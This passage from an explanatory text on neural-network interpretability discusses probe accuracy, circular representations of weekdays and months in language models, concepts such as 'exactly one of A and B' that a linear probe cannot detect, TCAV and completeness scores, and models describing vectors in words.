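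However, low reverse accuracy doesn't show that a network ignores a direction. Larger versions of DINOv3 had better forward accuracy and worse reverse accuracy, and on two standard sets of test images the trained network scored lower in reverse than its untrained copy. When a network represents thousands of things, no one of them can account for much of the variation in its activations. Sentiment might account for 1% of the variation in a language model's activations and still determine the next word. Low reverse accuracy is therefore a reason not to treat a probed direction as one of the network's main axes, but testing whether the network uses the direction requires an intervention.

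### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature with several dimensions is a combination of simpler ones. For example, location splits into latitude and longitude if the two vary independently, and dog breed splits into individual breeds because no two occur together. A feature is *irreducible* if no choice of axes splits it in either of these ways.

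Their main example is the days of the week, which several language models place around a circle in calendar order. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, since fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. A weighted sum handles such a concept badly. To find a steering vector for "one day later", a researcher might average the steps from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on through Sunday to Monday. The average is zero, because each day is added once and subtracted once. Moving one day later is a rotation, so adding a fixed vector can't do it from every starting day.

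A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents that each fire on a small part of it, because two general axes describing every point would both be active most of the time. A list of coefficients would show several latents for different days but not how they are arranged. Engels and colleagues recovered the arrangement by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and plotting what each group reconstructs.

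Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle that represents the days of the week. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B completed 29. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

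A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama-3.1-8B also arranges months in a circle but doesn't calculate by going round it. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier result if the model reads the starting month from the circle and does the addition elsewhere. An intervention can therefore show that a structure matters without showing how the network uses it.

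Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between the days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as it would if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

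They then used sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards the next or previous one. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far along a direction for early and late times, outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle, rather than into the gaps between neighbouring days.

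So for these models, seven separate latents may fairly describe the days of the week, with the order of the days visible only in the angles between the latents. But days are discrete, and the result may not hold for something continuous such as colour.

### "A and not B"

A concept can also depend on a combination of features. Suppose a model has one feature, A, for a question in French and another, B, for a reply in French, each either 0 or 1:

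| A | B | A and not B | Exactly one of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no | no |

The sum A − B is above ½ only when a French question gets a reply in another language, so a probe can detect "A and not B" perfectly. Its weights are still slightly misleading, because the probe scores the first row 0 and the third row −1, although the concept is equally absent from both.

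No weighted sum can detect "exactly one", which is true when only one side of the exchange is in French. With weights w₁ and w₂ and an offset b, the two "yes" rows require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two "no" rows require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, contradicting the first result. If all four rows are equally common, the "yes" and "no" examples both average (½, ½), so the mean difference is zero and a reader would conclude that neither feature matters.

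TCAV's summary score also does not detect the network's use of A here. A smooth version of the rule is A + B − 2AB, whose derivative along A is 1 − 2B. This derivative is positive for one "yes" row and negative for the other, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which counts as no relation. Removing A from the running network does reveal that the network uses it, because the output changes whenever A was present.

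If the network has already computed whether exactly one side is in French and stored the result along a separate direction, a probe can find that direction. A dictionary with features only for A and B would leave it in the residual.

Yeh and colleagues describe a *completeness score* that can detect a missing feature. To compute it, researchers train a flexible model to recover the network's answers from the concept readings alone. They then subtract the accuracy of guessing from both the model's accuracy and the network's, and divide the first result by the second. If the network's answer depends on whether an odd number of ten independent yes-or-no features are present, readings of all ten give a score of 1, but readings of only nine give 0 because the missing feature alone can reverse the answer.

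### Descriptions in words

Some methods make a language model describe a vector in words. One attraction of these methods is that a sentence can express "a French question with a reply in another language", which a list of coefficients can't. In one approach, researchers insert the vector into the model's activations in place of a word and ask the model what the word means.

A fluent model will produce some description of any vector, and it may name only the most prominent part, so a description that matches the largest coefficients is encouraging but not conclusive. For example, in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, descriptions of the whole medical steering vector were less consistent than descriptions of its parts. A fair test would be to build vectors from known positive and negative amounts of known features, include some random vectors, and count how often the description correctly identifies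 the features and their amounts. When a description of a real vector conflicts with its coefficients, removing the feature on which they differ and rerunning the model can help show which is right.
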